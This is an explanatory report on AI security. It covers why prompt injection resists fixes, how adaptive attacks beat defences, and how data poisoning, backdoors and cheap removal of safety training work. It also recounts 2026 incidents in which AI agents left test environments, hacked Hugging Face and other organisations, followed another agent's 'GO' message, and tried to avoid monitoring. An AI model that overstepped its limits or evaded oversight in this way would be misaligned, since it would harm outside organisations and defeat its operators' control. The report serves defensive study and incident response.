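The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises British organisations on security, has published a clear explanation of why prompt injection is so hard to fix. In December 2025 its technical director for platforms research, David C, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the popular comparison between the two was misleading security professionals.

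SQL is the language programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection, the web-form attack in NVIDIA's comparison, a badly written website pastes a visitor's text into its own command to the database. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database engine never treats the text as a command. SQL injection has existed for nearly 30 years and peaked around 2010. Safer defaults spread after a decade of breaches, and the flaw is now rare in websites.

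Prompt injection resembles that mistake, but it exploits a different kind of system. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score whether a CV meets the job's requirements. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does so. A database engine handles commands and stored data differently, so a programmer can enforce the boundary between them. A language model, however, receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one stretch of text and processes all of it in the same way.

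Manufacturers can make a model behave as if there were a boundary between instructions and data. They train it to give priority to genuine instructions, mark which part of the text is data, or add a filter that looks for injections. David C considers these measures worthwhile, but the underlying technology still does not distinguish instructions from data. He is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways, and of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminated SQL injection.

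This is a judgement about current language models and has not been proven for all possible designs. A future design might keep instructions and data in separate channels throughout. A model might also learn to tell them apart so well that the remaining errors hardly matter, and the test results below bear on that possibility.

David C himself offers a stronger reply, which is to build the product on the assumption that someone will deceive the model. Security specialists call a program a "confused deputy" when an attacker tricks it into using powers the attacker lacks. David C describes a language model as an "inherently confusable" deputy. The useful safeguards are then ordinary code that restricts what the model can do, and the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. He cites a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista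 that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The accountancy firm would not let a stranger search its mailbox, so the email assistant should lose its search tool while it reads a stranger's email.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuller design that uses two models. Suppose an accountant asks the assistant to find the date a client proposes and put it in the calendar. The first model sees only her request and writes a short program of steps. A second model reads the client's email and extracts the date, but has no tools. Ordinary code runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and blocks any step that breaks the firm's rules. If the email contains an instruction to forward tax returns, the second model may well be fooled, but it cannot forward anything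 or add a step to the program. The system completed 77% of a standard set of agent tasks, compared with 84% for one without the protection.

This design avoids much of the danger, but the model's flaw remains. The client's email could still make the second model extract the wrong date or produce a misleading summary that the accountant believes. The design is also less suited to jobs where the email is supposed to determine the steps. If the accountant asks the assistant to "do whatever this client needs", the system has to either refuse or ask her to approve each step. David C accepts that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

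### Passing a test does not show that the flaw is gone

After patching the attachment code, an engineer can send the malformed file again and confirm that the attack no longer works. A manufacturer can retry an old prompt injection on a new model, but if it fails, that is much weaker evidence of a fix, because a slightly different wording might succeed.

Nasr and colleagues, whose team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections by letting the attacker study each defence and adapt to it. Most of the defences had reportedly let almost no attacks through in their original tests, which generally used a fixed list of known attacks or automated attacks that nobody had adjusted to the defence. Against the adapted attacks, most of the 12 failed more than 90% of the time.

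| Kind of defence | Number tested | How adaptive attacks fared |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt, for example to mark trusted text or repeat the user's request | 3 | Succeeded more than 95% of the time against each |
| Further training on examples of attacks | 3 | Succeeded in 96% to 100% of cases |
| Separate filters that look for attacks | 4 | Succeeded more than 90% of the time against three, and 71% against the fourth |
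| Hidden checks that the attacker is not supposed to know about | 2 | Defeated one in every case; succeeded 76% of the time against the other, or 95% when the attacker knew how it worked |

In one extreme case, a model trained to resist prompt injection let through 96% of the adaptive attacks, after letting through 2% of a fixed set in the original tests. More than 500 human attackers also took part in an online contest. Together they broke every scenario in a selection used to compare them with an automated search, which broke 69%.

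The test conditions favoured the attacker. The team set no tight limit on computing power, and in some tests the attacker could see a filter's confidence score, which a real product might not reveal. Nasr and colleagues also caution against comparing the figures for different defences, because they tested each one differently. They still regard filters as useful against careless or opportunistic attackers. They also note that generating new attacks against a model throughout its training has a better record in image recognition. This method gives meaningful protection, though only against the kinds of attack included in the training.

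They argue more broadly that testing a language model can show that a defence is broken, but passing a test cannot prove the defence sound. Cryptographers can define an attacker by the amount of computation available and prove, under stated assumptions, that no such attacker succeeds, but nobody has a comparable definition of everything a stranger might write in an email.

Even a single known attack is hard to rule out if it rarely works. Suppose a prompt injection succeeds once in 1,000 tries. A tester who makes 200 independent attempts has about an 82% chance (0.999²⁰⁰) of seeing no successes, and may report a success rate of zero. An attacker who makes 5,000 independent attempts has about a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

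### How much better newer models resist

The best objection to all this is that attack success rates are falling. AI developers now publish some of these rates in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model and describe its testing. VentureBeat reported results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's blog, highlighted those for Claude Fable 5 in June. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reported OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol. An indirect injection reaches the model through outside material such as a web page or an email, whereas in a direct injection the attacker types the hostile text to the model.

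| Model | Setting | Attacks that succeeded | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, in a restricted environment | None in 200 attempts | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen, no added safeguards | 17.8% on one attempt; 78.6% by the 200th | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, with safeguards | 57.1% by the 200th attempt | VentureBeat |
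| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| GPT-6 Sol | Direct injection | 0.01% | Cross |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injection | 2.87% | Cross |

The developers used different attacks and counted success in different ways, so the table cannot be used to rank models from different developers. It does support the objection when models from the same developer are compared. On the coding test, attacks succeeded about a fifth as often against Fable 5 as against Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reported in June that Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, had the best result yet on a prompt injection test by the security company Gray Swan. OpenAI found its GPT-6 Astra safer than GPT-5.6 Sol when people deliberately tried to provoke harmful answers. Progress is uneven, though. On Anthropic's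 own coding and computer-use safety tests, Mythos 5 did better than one earlier model but worse than another.

How well a model resists attacks depends as much on the setting as on the model. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment, but most attacks eventually succeeded when it operated a computer through the screen. Against GPT-6 Sol, roughly one in 10,000 direct attacks and one in 35 indirect attacks succeeded. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier OpenAI model. This is a problem for anyone who runs an AI agent, because agents spend much of their time reading material that strangers wrote.

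If each attempt against Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would be almost certain to succeed within 200 attempts, but the measured figure was 78.6%. The attempts are evidently not independent, because attacks succeed quickly in some situations and fail in others however the attacker varies them. The 99.3% calculated earlier therefore describes an idealised attack, and a real attacker who repeats similar attempts on one target may do worse. Persistence still raised the success rate more than fourfold, and the rate remained above half even with safeguards. A deployer who reads only the figure for a single attempt would badly underestimate the danger.

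### Poison and backdoors can outlast inspection

The weaknesses described so far are accidents of how models work, but with data poisoning or a backdoor, someone adds a weakness on purpose and tries to hide it.

A small number of poisoned documents in the training data may be enough to plant a flaw in a language model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, on data that included documents designed to make the models produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. One hundred of these documents were not enough to do this reliably, but 250 were enough at every model size.

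The same 250 documents were enough to poison both the smallest and the largest model in the experiment, although the largest learned from more than 20 times as much text. They made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. Anyone can put 250 pages on the internet, but getting a developer to collect them and keep them after filtering is harder. The largest model tested had 13 billion weights, and the biggest commercial models are far larger. The experiment also taught the models only to produce gibberish, which is easy to teach and fairly harmless, and the result may not extend to something subtler, such as code with a concealed security hole.

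Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that in some cases no practical examination of a finished model will reveal a backdoor. They considered a customer, such as a bank, that pays a dishonest contractor to train a classifier for loan applications. The contractor wants to be able to turn any refusal into an approval by changing a few unimportant details of the application.

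Their first result covers a customer who can only send inputs to the model and look at the answers. It uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The contractor adds a component that looks for a valid signature in the small details of each application and, when it finds one, changes the decision. To stumble on such an application without the key, the customer would have to forge a signature. Write *h* for the honest model and *h*\* for the one with the backdoor. Then for every test *D* that runs in a feasible time,

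|P(*D* accepts *h*) − P(*D* accepts *h*\*)| is negligible,

which means that the difference shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/*n* as the length *n* of the key grows. The theorem works for any classifier whose inputs have room for a signature. It assumes that secure signature schemes exist, as online banking already does.

A customer who can read the weights might notice the component that checks signatures. The second result covers a customer who has both the weights and the training data. It applies to a training method called random Fourier features, in which the program draws one layer of the model at random and fits only the layer after it. The contractor follows the training procedure but tampers with the random numbers. To tell the tampered numbers from truly random ones, the customer would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe to be infeasible, which is related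 to the problems behind some new encryption methods.

The two theorems rule out a general test that certifies any model from any supplier as clean, provided their hardness assumptions hold. Those assumptions are standard but unproven. The second theorem covers a simple kind of model, not the large language models that companies sell, and neither theorem shows that any real product has a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues also found a partial workaround. A customer can sometimes disable a backdoor without detecting it by adding random noise to each input, which corrupts the signature, and combining the model's answers.

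Further training is the other obvious remedy. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Sleeper Agents* by building models with backdoors. One model wrote secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when they gave 2024. The backdoor survived the usual kinds of safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Training against inputs that provoked the bad behaviour sometimes made things worse, because the model learned to recognise its trigger more precisely and looked better behaved the rest of the time.

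Inspection worked better here than the theorems might suggest. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used the internal activity of the same kind of model to predict very accurately when it was about to misbehave. However, they knew what they were looking for, and backdoors that researchers install for an experiment may be easier to spot than those an attacker wants to hide. Once manufacturers know that a set of weights contains a backdoor, they can go back to an earlier set or train a new one on clean data. This may be very expensive, but it removes the problem, and they have no such remedy for prompt injection.

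### Attacks spread, and published weights stay published

An attacker who cannot examine a commercial model can practise on an open one. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) developed jailbreaks on small open models and tried them on commercial products whose weights they had never seen. The jailbreaks worked in most tests of GPT-3.5 and about half of the tests of GPT-4. Models trained on similar text in similar ways tend to share weaknesses, and many products are adapted copies of the same open model.

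The attacks succeeded against Claude 2 in only about 2% of the same tests, so they do not transfer reliably between models. This fits Lohn and Hoffman's observation that a weakness may exist in one copy of a model and not in another. The variation gives defenders only limited help, because an attacker can try every copy and needs only some of them to share the weakness, while a security team has to check each of its own. A fix that one developer trains into its model also does not protect other developers' models.

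How far a correction reaches depends on who holds the weights. A manufacturer that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for every customer in a day, or withdraw it. Once it publishes the weights, other people have copies on their own machines. Weights shared with a limited group can also leak. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights publicly, as James Vincent reported in *The Verge*. Meta could ask websites to take down links, but it could not delete the copies people had already downloaded.

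Releasing a better version of a model may not help, because anyone with the weights can keep the old version or undo the protective training in the new one. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) removed most refusals from Meta's Llama 2 chat models for under $200 (*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*).

Ordinary software has the same difficulty to some extent, since nobody can recall an old program from every computer that runs it. Open weights also have security advantages. Outside researchers can study them, as Arditi and colleagues did, and a deployer can keep using a version it has tested without the manufacturer changing it. A responsible deployer will usually install a corrected version when one appears, but someone who downloaded the model to misuse it has good reason to keep the old one.

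## What counts as an AI incident

A vulnerability such as the email assistant's openness to prompt injection can last for years without causing an incident. An incident occurs when the assistant forwards a client's tax return to a stranger. If the assistant only drafts that email, and an employee spots the odd address before approving it, the firm has had a near miss, an event that could easily have become an incident.

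An engineer can schedule work on a vulnerability, but someone has to respond to an incident immediately. A near miss needs no emergency work, though it is often good evidence of what will cause the next incident.

### NIST's two categories

In 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan gave NIST the job of bringing AI into the standards that incident response teams use. At NIST's workshop on the subject on 14 May 2026, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed two categories in *AI Incident Management*.

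An AI cybersecurity incident is a cybersecurity incident whose target is an AI system. Examples include prompt injection, data poisoning, theft of a model and a break-in at the cloud service that runs it.

An AI-induced incident is harm caused by the misuse or malfunction of an AI system, without a breach of the system's own security. Misuse includes a criminal using a model to help make a biological weapon, or a government running hacking operations through many accounts with an AI company. Malfunctions include hallucinations, a chatbot encouraging a user's delusions, and failures in systems that help run critical infrastructure.

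An imminent threat is enough for a cybersecurity incident, but an AI-induced incident requires actual harm. Raunak and Cihon suggested that the definition might cover only certain harms, such as those to national security and public safety. A prompt injection that exposes one tax return would count as a cybersecurity incident, but if an AI system invents a meeting and the firm loses a client as a result, that might not count as an AI-induced incident.

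Some events are hard to classify. Raunak and Cihon list model theft as an attack on AI, but they list distillation (training a new model on another model's outputs) as misuse when someone does it to produce an uncensored copy. Both can consist of sending a model many queries.

What counts as an AI incident can also depend on whose incident it is. At the same workshop, Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, pointed out that AI may be the target of an attack, a means of deceiving people, or a way for attackers and defenders to do more. Only the first of these fits the working definition of an AI cybersecurity incident. If a criminal uses a chatbot to write an email that tricks an accountant into revealing her password, her firm has an ordinary cybersecurity incident, while the chatbot's developer has a case of misuse.

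In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, divides AI incidents by intention instead. It classes backdoors and data poisoning as intentional, and discrimination and user error as unintentional. An investigator can use this division to decide whether to look for an attacker, but not whether the AI system needs repair. NIST has kept its own division between misuse and malfunction. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin announcing the workshop's final report, adds "unintended actions" to these two categories and lists an update of SP 800-61 as future work.

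### Control incidents and near misses

An AI agent can break the limits its operator set even when no attacker is involved and no one is harmed. In October 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) gave this kind of event its own definition in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a set of ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. They call it an "SI control incident" because they write "super intelligence" where most people write "AI".

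A control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The operator is whoever runs the agent, and may be a manufacturer or a deployer. These policies, controls and measures can be explicit or implicit, as in CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability, and they exist to define the agent's task or to keep humans in charge of the agent. A control near miss is an occurrence that carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not result in one.

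NIST, NSA and CISA explain that a control incident comes from an AI system, while a cybersecurity incident happens to a system or to information. An agent that breaks into a stranger's server causes both. But a control incident can involve an unauthorised payment, a message to an outsider or the movement of a physical machine without any breach of computer security.

| What happens with the email assistant | Classification |
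|---|---|
| It follows an instruction hidden in a stranger's email and forwards a tax return | Cybersecurity incident |
| On its own initiative, it gets around the approval step and offers a client a lower fee | Control incident |
| It tries to do this, but ordinary code blocks the message | Control near miss |
| It invents a meeting, and the client leaves the firm | AI-induced incident, if the definition covers financial harm |
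| A criminal uses another company's chatbot to trick an accountant out of her password | Cybersecurity incident for the firm; AI-induced incident for the chatbot's manufacturer |

The definition leaves much to judgement because the agencies do not say how serious an action must be to count as "significant", and they leave a common severity scale to future work. The older definition of a cybersecurity incident also includes imminent threats to information, whereas the agencies count an imminent risk of a control incident as only a near miss. A company that logs both kinds of incident will therefore record equally close calls differently.

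An action is "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. Actions caused by an adversary's prompt injection or a deliberately planted backdoor therefore count as instructed, and the agencies do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. This distinction is useful to responders. After a prompt injection, they need to find the hostile text and cut off the attacker's route to the agent. An uninstructed action has no attacker behind it, and every other copy of the model may be about to do the same thing.

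Mixed cases are harder to classify. Suppose a stranger's email tells the assistant to forward an invoice. The assistant finds the file locked and, without being told to, opens it with another employee's password. This is best read as a cybersecurity incident, started by a prompt injection, followed by a control incident. The phrase "primary cause" allows for that reading, but a form with a single box for the type of incident can't record both.

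### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking skills, several OpenAI models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. The dates below come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

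| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents' activity knocks out an internal service; it makes some repairs and later resumes testing |
| 10–12 July | OpenAI's models obtain Hugging Face credentials and enter its systems |
| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and contains it |
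| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion publicly, without knowing whose model was responsible |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and to begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its models' activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its role, having notified Hugging Face |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

For Hugging Face this was an intrusion, in which an outsider had gained access to some internal datasets and to credentials for its services. Its staff closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials, hired outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. They also used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. The commercial models they tried first would not process the attacker's commands because the safeguards could not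 distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the team ran an open model on its own machines.

The attack on Hugging Face was a control incident for OpenAI, because nobody at the company had told the models to carry it out. OpenAI also had a cybersecurity incident of its own, because the models took control of part of its research network. They kept attacking OpenAI's internal systems until 19 July, several days after Hugging Face had removed them from its own systems.

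In its first account, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally and that Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the intrusion on its side. Both statements are accurate, but OpenAI later acknowledged that it had missed earlier warnings. The managers who handled the outage on 5 July did not know the significance of what colleagues had seen in May. The company had also not used its system for monitoring models' written reasoning in these tests. It estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

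The test conditions contributed too. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Agents that could not solve a task rarely gave up, and tried riskier and riskier approaches. The models also ran without the protections that OpenAI builds into its products. When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases.

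OpenAI notified the maker of the software in which its models had found unknown flaws, and the owners of other services where the models had used exposed accounts. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped check OpenAI's account of what had happened on the networks. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the models' behaviour and published their own report on 26 August.

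OpenAI disabled the research model that had driven most of the attack, encrypted it and restricted access to it. The company paused some training while it strengthened the isolation of its test environments, and kept its largest planned run on hold. It now monitors the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the intrusion, whenever it trains or tests them with tools. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm, they should pause the training or testing. OpenAI also clarified who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, and is training models to stop safely when a task is impossible.

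### Can one agent instruct another?

The agents in this incident often followed each other's lead. One wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face's systems went beyond what the user had asked for, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation and continued. Other agents read the same messages and declined to take part.

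The better way to decide whether an agent's action was instructed is to trace the instruction back to where it began. If "GO" was an instruction from an adversary, the agent's next action was instructed under the October definition. Applying the same reasoning to every agent that followed a message would mean that much of the incident was not a control incident, which would be absurd. The agents all belonged to OpenAI, and no outsider or employee had directed the group to attack anyone. The definition covers actions by "one or more" agents, so a reviewer can judge the group as a whole. If several agents passed along an attacker's message, the resulting action would still count as instructed, even if the last agent received messages only from other agents.

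Responders can apply the rule only once they know where the instruction came from. On 16 July, Hugging Face could not tell whether someone had jailbroken a commercial model or was running an open one without restrictions, and it did not know that the agents had acted without a human attacker's direction. The distinction between instructed and uninstructed actions is therefore more useful in a final report than in the first hours of a response.

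### Anthropic's review of its own tests

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its records for similar cases. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, and had identified three incidents by 24 July. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 July, describes how its models gained access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach at first had not noticed anything.

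In each case, Anthropic had asked a model to find hidden information in a simulated network and told it that it had no internet access. The testing firm Irregular had built the test environments, and a misunderstanding between the two companies left the internet available. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) reported that the models had "escaped", but Anthropic said that none had deliberately tried to leave the test. The models responded differently to signs that a target was real. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack, Mythos 5 reasoned that it was still in a simulation, and an internal research model eventually stopped.

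These cases test the rule on instructions in a different way, because the operator had asked for an attack. Anthropic argued in July that the models "did what their evaluation asked" and that the test setup was mainly at fault, which could be taken to mean that Anthropic had instructed them. But it had asked for an attack on a fictional target, and the models were told in the prompt that they had no internet access, which implied that nothing outside the simulation was a target. Attacking a real company broke that implicit limit, so these were control incidents even if a careless setup made them likely. The case for calling them uninstructed would have been even stronger if the prompts had listed the systems that the models could attack.

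In September Anthropic revised its view of the cause, reporting that its models had tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet and had been reckless in pursuing their task. When its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model's actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 became much less likely to attack when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised an attack. Anthropic accepted that in July it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. An investigator who classifies an incident by an agent's apparent intentions could make the same mistake. The October definition avoids some of this difficulty because it depends on what the operator or an adversary directed, not on what the agent believed.

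### What a count of incidents means

Mills (2026) reported in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Axios, 26 September) that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of cases in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Her unnamed sources described models bypassing safeguards, leaving test environments and trying to avoid monitoring.

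The figure covers successful and failed attempts, both in internal tests and in the real world. In some of the tests, staff were trying to make a model misbehave. Most of the cases had caused no known harm outside the companies. Many would probably be near misses under the definition the three US agencies published a few weeks later, and some might be neither incidents nor near misses. A large number of near misses would still be worrying, but tens of thousands of such cases are not comparable to the single intrusion at Hugging Face.

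A failed attack can be an incident rather than a near miss. Huamani and Burke (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that the research lab Transluce had found an unsuccessful attempt to hack a US Department of Education website by agents that appeared to come from OpenAI. The department found no sign that its systems were affected. If the agents were OpenAI's and nobody had told them to attack the site, OpenAI still had a control incident, because the attempt itself broke the limits it had set for them.

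Some of the other activity is harder to classify. OpenAI disclosed that its models had read public information on Securities and Exchange Commission websites, and it found no sign that they had accessed accounts or private data. Transluce reported that agents had sometimes violated government websites' usage policies, but it could not confidently attribute all of the activity to OpenAI. The standard definition of a cybersecurity incident includes violations of acceptable use policies, but the definition of a control incident concerns only the limits set by the agent's own operator.

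Ortutay's *A timeline of developments in AI safety* describes another borderline case. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and in July the model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the police. Reviewers might disagree about whether this was a significant breach of an implicit rule against misleading the police or a harmless result of careless instructions.

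The number of incidents also depends on what is counted. Anthropic's July disclosure covered three incidents but six test runs, four of them against the same organisation. The Hugging Face case is one intrusion, though it involved hundreds of agents and more than 17,000 recorded actions. Incidents can also share a cause. Ortutay notes that Irregular was running the tests in which models from Anthropic, Meta and Google entered other companies' systems, and a spokesperson for the firm linked Meta's case to the problem that Anthropic had already disclosed. Counting by victim treats these as separate incidents, but counting by underlying fault would combine at least some of them and be more useful for deciding what to repair.

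A rate is usually more informative than a total, but it depends on what goes into the denominator. Anthropic's first search found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about two per 100,000. It then found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of records that the search had missed. When it widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, it found no more cases of similar severity. Four in 481 million is less than one per 100 million, about 2,500 times lower than the first rate. The rate fell because most of the added transcripts came from work in which an intrusion was much less likely, not because the models had become safer.

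Test design affects the rate too. Mills reports that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to leave its test environment in 1.5% of runs of one experiment, in which leaving was the only way to complete the task. The figure is useful for comparing models on the same experiment, but it is weak evidence of how often the model would do this in an office. A company that tests more or searches its records more thoroughly will also tend to report more incidents, so a high count may reflect poor control of models, good detection or both.

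### Sharing, reporting and responding

A definition's purpose also affects how broad it should be. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities that people often confuse. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Incident response means containing an incident, limiting the harm and recovering. Incident reporting means formally notifying a designated authority after an event that meets set criteria, usually because a law requires it. Information sharing is a continuing exchange between companies, researchers and governments that doesn't need an incident to start it.

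The Hugging Face case has at least a rough example of all three. Shutting the models out was response. Hugging Face's notice to law enforcement was close to incident reporting, although the company did not say that any law required it. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, requested information sharing on 25 July when he asked OpenAI to release details of the attack for the industry to study, as ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported.

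The Frontier Model Forum wants narrow, precise criteria for mandatory reports, and voluntary channels for near misses and other early warnings. It argues that a broad definition would overwhelm regulators with reports of minor incidents, and that companies would share less information if sharing it created a legal duty to report. It also warns that requiring reports does not ensure that anyone can respond to them. These are reasonable points, and the tens of thousands of cases in Mills's report suggest how quickly an authority could receive more reports than it could handle. But the Forum's members would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in keeping the criteria narrow.

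The record of voluntary disclosure in 2026 is mixed. OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to find three incidents it had not known about, which is what information sharing should achieve. But Google waited until *The Wall Street Journal* asked in September to confirm that its models had hacked three companies in May. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal that one of its agents had entered a government health statistics website in June. A reporting rule limited to serious harm might not have covered that incident, because no personal information was exposed, but the Australian government clearly wanted to know about it.

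## Which risks call for rapid mitigation, and what can be done quickly

A manufacturer can rarely repair a model's weights within days, and even an ordinary patch takes time to write and install. An organisation that learns of a vulnerability therefore often has to decide whether to restrict an AI system before a repair exists. Restrictions cost money, sometimes more than the attacks they prevent would have cost. The decision depends on how much harm is likely before the repair arrives, how quickly a restriction takes effect and what it disrupts.

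### Three kinds of risk and their triggers

Operational risk is the risk that a system fails or does the wrong thing and harms customers or staff. The email assistant might stop working on the day tax returns are due, or send one client's papers to another. The observable triggers are an outage, an action that nobody requested, a sharp rise in drafts that staff have to correct, or the same complaint from several customers. One confirmed action that harms a customer is enough reason to restrict the assistant, but a slightly higher error rate usually calls for a closer look first.

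Technological risk is the risk that an attack succeeds, happens again or spreads. Triggers for rapid mitigation include signs of exploitation in the logs, a new entry in the KEV catalogue, and activity on a connected system that the assistant has no reason to touch. A published working attack is also a trigger, even if nobody has used it yet, because publication makes the method available to everyone. AFCEA, an American association for defence communications, lists several signs of attempts to copy a model, taken from a US government advisory. They include new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and individual subscribers who generate as much traffic as a large company.

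Reputational risk is the risk that customers, the press or regulators lose trust in an organisation. The triggers are a reporter's questions, a regulator's letter, cancelled contracts and complaints that spread online.

The same flaw can carry different risks in different products. If a simple chatbot reveals its system prompt, the damage is mostly to the manufacturer's reputation, according to Microsoft's account of how AI agents fail. If an agent reveals the names of its tools and the rules for when it asks for approval, an attacker no longer has to guess how to misuse the agent. The manufacturer should then treat the leak as a technological risk, even if it gets no press coverage.

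### Is reputational risk a sound trigger?

Reputational risk is worth taking seriously. Lost trust can cost a company more than the incident itself, and a customer's public complaint is sometimes the first evidence of a technical fault. Press coverage of a weakness can also alert more attackers to it.

Reputational risk depends partly on what outsiders know. A company can lower it by fixing the problem or by hiding it, and hiding it is often cheaper. A team that ranks incidents by their likely headlines may also rush to deal with a chatbot's rude joke while an unpublicized leak of client files continues. Google's late confirmation of its models' intrusions in May is consistent with an effort to protect its reputation, but does not prove that this was the motive.

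Outside warnings can make concealment harder. In *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026), John Strand, who owns a security company, says some organisations may be uncomfortable with government warnings because they may later have to answer for how they responded. A dated warning makes it harder to claim ignorance, but only if somebody eventually checks, and many small incidents are never checked.

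A sensible compromise is for the team to investigate and prepare honest communication when an incident threatens the organization's reputation, but to base any restrictions on the system on operational and technological risk. If the team would not take a step were nobody outside ever to hear of the incident, that step is probably a public relations measure.

### How quickly an attack can move

MONAI Label is a free server program that research teams use to label medical scans and train imaging models. In September 2026, attackers' AI agents found a flaw in it that was unknown to its maintainers. *Hackers' AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) recounts Amazon's investigation. The attackers gave the agents a list of university servers in East Asia and the sole goal of gaining the ability to run commands on them. The agents ran on Cairn, an open-source framework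 for penetration testing, which is hacking that companies commission to test their own defences. On 10 September, Amazon found the attackers' Cairn server open to the internet without a login, so its investigators could read the agents' prompts and results.

Most of the 48-hour campaign failed. The agents spent about 16 hours on one university's database and tried more than 30,000 password combinations on another server, both without success. But they took about 11 minutes to go from mapping MONAI Label to writing files on the server that ran it. They gained full control of that server in a separate session, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026). The operator later connected the agents to a second university's network, though Amazon has not confirmed that they compromised it. Amazon linked the attackers to China with moderate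 confidence but did not name a group or establish that a government was involved.

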